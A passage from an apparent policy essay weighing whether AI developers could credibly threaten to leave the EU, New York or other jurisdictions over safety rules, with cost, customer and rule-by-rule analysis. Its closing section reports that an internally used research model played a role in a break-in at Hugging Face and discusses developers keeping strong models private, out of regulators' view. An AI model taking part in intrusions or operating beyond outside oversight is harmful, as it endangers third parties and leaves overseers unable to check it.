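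Nagrath makes a better point about companies that sell many other things besides AI. She compares Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year with about $13 billion from AI, a projection from January 2025 that is now out of date. A fine of 3% of the company's total revenue would be $8.5 billion, around two-thirds of that worldwide AI revenue. She cites the Act's highest limit, 7%, which applies to banned uses of AI, not to the duties for general-purpose models.

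Microsoft or Google could therefore reasonably withhold one AI product from Europe over even a modest risk of a large fine. Neither would gain by leaving entirely, because it would give up all its other European business to protect a small part of it. Anthropic, by contrast, sells nearly nothing but AI, so it has no other business for a fine to threaten, and withdrawing its models would mean leaving entirely.

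#### New York's smaller bill

A threat to leave New York is weaker than a threat to leave the EU because, although New York is a smaller market to give up, compliance there costs much less. At the lowest margin, complying with the state's rules would have to cost almost eleven times the assumed $50 million before leaving saved money. This estimate excludes the national customers that Anthropic would lose. If they were worth as much as its New York business, every break-even figure for New York would double.

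The $50 million also overstates what Anthropic would save by leaving New York. The company would still write a safety framework for California and Europe, so it might avoid only $5 million of work.

### Testing a model once

Platforms pay for news separately in each country. If three countries each charge a platform $45 million a year, leaving one saves it $45 million a year. Safety duties mostly apply to the model, which is the same everywhere, so a developer does most of the work once. Suppose testing a model and writing up the results costs $40 million, and three countries each require another $5 million of local paperwork. The developer spends $55 million in total, and leaving one country saves it $5 million.

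The inequality should count only the costs that a company would avoid by leaving. For news payments, that is nearly the whole cost. For safety tests, it is a small fraction once a second country requires them, because the developer would still have to test for that country. The first country to require tests faces the most believable threat, since the developer could avoid all $40 million by leaving. Each country that copies the rule makes threats against the earlier ones less believable. A developer that wants to stop such rules therefore has to act early, which may be why companies fought SB 1047 so much harder than the laws that followed.

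This depends on governments accepting one another's tests. If each required its own method and its own approved laboratory, the developer would pay most of the $40 million three times, and the comparison between the costs of complying and leaving would look more like the one for news payments.

Costs that arise once per model can recur several times a year. Anthropic, for example, has replaced Opus 4.7 with 4.8, then 5, then 5.5. Developers probably need to repeat only part of the work for minor versions, but a law that required full tests for every update would cost them several times as much as one that required full tests only for major releases. A developer would still bear that cost if it sold models anywhere, so leaving New York would do little to reduce it.

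### What customers would use instead

If only one developer left, most of its customers could switch to another within days or weeks. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Spellbook did this by choice over a business dispute, and a customer whose supplier had left the country would have a stronger reason to switch.

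An exit threat is weaker when customers can switch suppliers this easily. Anthropic is especially exposed because its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. If Anthropic left Europe and one of them needed a single supplier for all its offices, Anthropic could lose that customer's American business as well as its European business.

OpenAI's departure would hurt governments differently from Anthropic's because the two companies have different customers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and many of them are voters who would notice at once. Politicians would hear about Anthropic's departure from employers first, because the company earns about three-quarters of its revenue from businesses that each spend at least $100,000 a year.

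#### Chinese models

Few Europeans use Chinese models directly. Nagrath reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Among German companies that use AI, more than 76% rely on American models, 2% on DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, another Chinese family.

These figures show what people choose while the American models are on sale, so they are weak evidence of what people would do without them. Traffic to chatbot websites also leaves out the use of open-weight models inside other companies' products. For example, the coding tool Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, is built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. American hosting companies offer the larger Kimi K3 on machines in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, and a European host could do the same.

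A safety law strict enough to drive out OpenAI and Anthropic would apply to Moonshot too, but the EU might struggle to fine a company with no European assets or to recall weights that thousands of firms had already downloaded. The law would then have replaced developers that regulators could question with one they couldn't. European officials should worry more about this outcome than about having no AI at all.

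European developers are a weaker fallback. Nagrath cites a count of 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, of which seven are American and one is European. When Apple and Meta were holding back products in 2024, DW asked Alexandru Voica, head of corporate affairs at the AI video company Synthesia, whether European start-ups might fill the gap. He called this "make-believe", because rules too difficult for Meta's lawyers would also be too difficult for a smaller company's. Synthesia wanted lighter rules, but his point holds for any law that treats large and small developers alike.

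#### If all the leading developers withheld together

A government would have far more to fear if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withdrew, but each would then have a strong reason to return. Suppose five developers each earn $3 billion a year in the EU and all leave. The first to return could win a large part of the $15 billion they used to share, so none could rely on the others to stay away. In Canada, Google made a deal while Meta's block was already in force.

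The developers could not safely agree among themselves to prevent this, because competitors that agree to boycott a market risk breaking competition law in Europe and the United States. Each could still decide separately to leave if a rule made Europe unprofitable for all of them.

Anthropic's attitude to slowing down hints at how it would see a joint exit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as ruling out any pacing of frontier development by Anthropic alone. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. If it won't fall behind its rivals for safety reasons, it is unlikely to leave them the European market in protest.

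The US government could bring about a joint withdrawal more easily than the companies could, because an order to all of them would remove the temptation to return first.

### Which rules could make a developer leave

The table ranks six kinds of rule by how believable an exit threat would be, starting with the least believable. It assumes the developer already sells in a large market such as the EU.

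| Rule | What leaving would save | Most believable threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication duties | Almost nothing | None |
| 2. Incident reports | A few staff and some embarrassment | None |
| 3. Audits | Fees, staff time and some risk to secrets | Withholding a model from a small state |
| 4. Liability | Part of the expected damages | Withholding the riskiest products |
| 5. Pre-release approval | The wait, and the risk of refusal | Late launches |
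| 6. Bans and pauses | Possibly the developer's lead over its rivals | Moving training elsewhere |

Once a developer has published a safety framework for California, it saves nothing by leaving New York, and the document stays public either way.

Reporting incidents is slightly more burdensome because the reports can embarrass a company and give evidence to people who want to sue it. But incidents are rare compared with sales, and a serious one is likely to become public anyway. A developer that left a country to avoid reporting incidents would also alarm its customers elsewhere.

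Audits cost more and let outsiders see how a company works. Large listed companies already pay tens of millions of dollars a year to have their accounts audited, and few would give up a large market to avoid a second bill of that size. One audit could also satisfy several governments. Companies could more easily threaten to leave a small state that demanded its own auditor, or any government whose auditors wanted a copy of the model's weights.

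The cost of liability is harder to estimate because it depends on events that have never happened. Sacra notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of catastrophic liabilities beyond what its insurance would cover. Suppose an EU law made Anthropic pay for any catastrophe that its European customers caused, and Anthropic estimated a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion claim. The expected cost would be $1 billion a year, which is close to Anthropic's entire European profit at the lowest margin but less than a third of its European profit at the middle margin.

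Leaving would remove only part of that risk. A customer in Brazil could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the hospital might still have a claim against the developer. I expect a developer would try raising its prices and dropping its most dangerous features, such as advanced hacking tools, before it gave up its ordinary business customers. A cap on damages would make it even less likely to leave.

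Pre-release approval ranks higher because the rule itself delays the product. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's European revenue by 20%, and approval takes three months. Waiting would cost about $160 million in profit at the middle margin, while leaving would cost $3.3 billion a year, so Anthropic should wait. It would lose few customers to competitors, because they would face the same delay. Anthropic could truthfully and credibly warn that Europeans would get the model late. A threat of full exit would become believable only if officials refused so many models, or took so long, that a developer had nothing current to sell.

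Bans and pauses would cost the most to comply with, but the threat to leave differs with the kind of ban. If a country forbids the sale of models above some level of capability, a developer that withholds them is obeying the law. It could also threaten to withdraw its older models, but that threat would be weak because those models would still be earning money.

A limit on training, by contrast, could make a developer lose its lead over competitors abroad, which may be worth more than its sales in any single country. If Britain or France stopped a company from training large models there, it could credibly threaten to train them elsewhere. The United States is the exception because it can use export controls to stop the chips from leaving. A pause that bound all the leading developers would also give each of them less reason to move, since none would gain on the others.

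### Keeping a model for internal use

A developer that dislikes rules on releasing models can decide not to release one. It would lose sales in every market, so this is a poor way to pressure a single government. But it could still use the model itself, which may be worth a great deal. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems help to build their own successors. The amended filing says that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point, defined in its own safety policy, where AI dramatically speeds up its progress.

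A strict rule that applied only on release could therefore lead a developer to use its strongest model privately and sell a weaker one. The public would avoid some risks from misuse, but outsiders would know less about the most capable systems. Models can also pose risks without being released. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

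Andrš argues that the AI Act may still cover models used only inside the company. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which seems to exclude these models. But the preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

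On that reading, a private model that answered some of ChatGPT's harder questions would be covered, because customers would depend on it. The case is less clear for a private model that only helped researchers design the next version of ChatGPT. The developer could argue that this is research, which the Act exempts before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that a model in daily use across a company is no longer a prototype. The developer's argument is serious, because a preamble guides judges but does not bind them as the articles do.

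The answer affects how useful an exit threat would be. If the Act covers private models only through the products that depend on them, a developer could escape the Act by leaving the EU altogether, at a cost of V. Keeping the model private while still selling other models in Europe might not be enough.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. A developer can't avoid this requirement by withholding a model from Californians, so a threat to withhold one gives the state no reason to drop the requirement.
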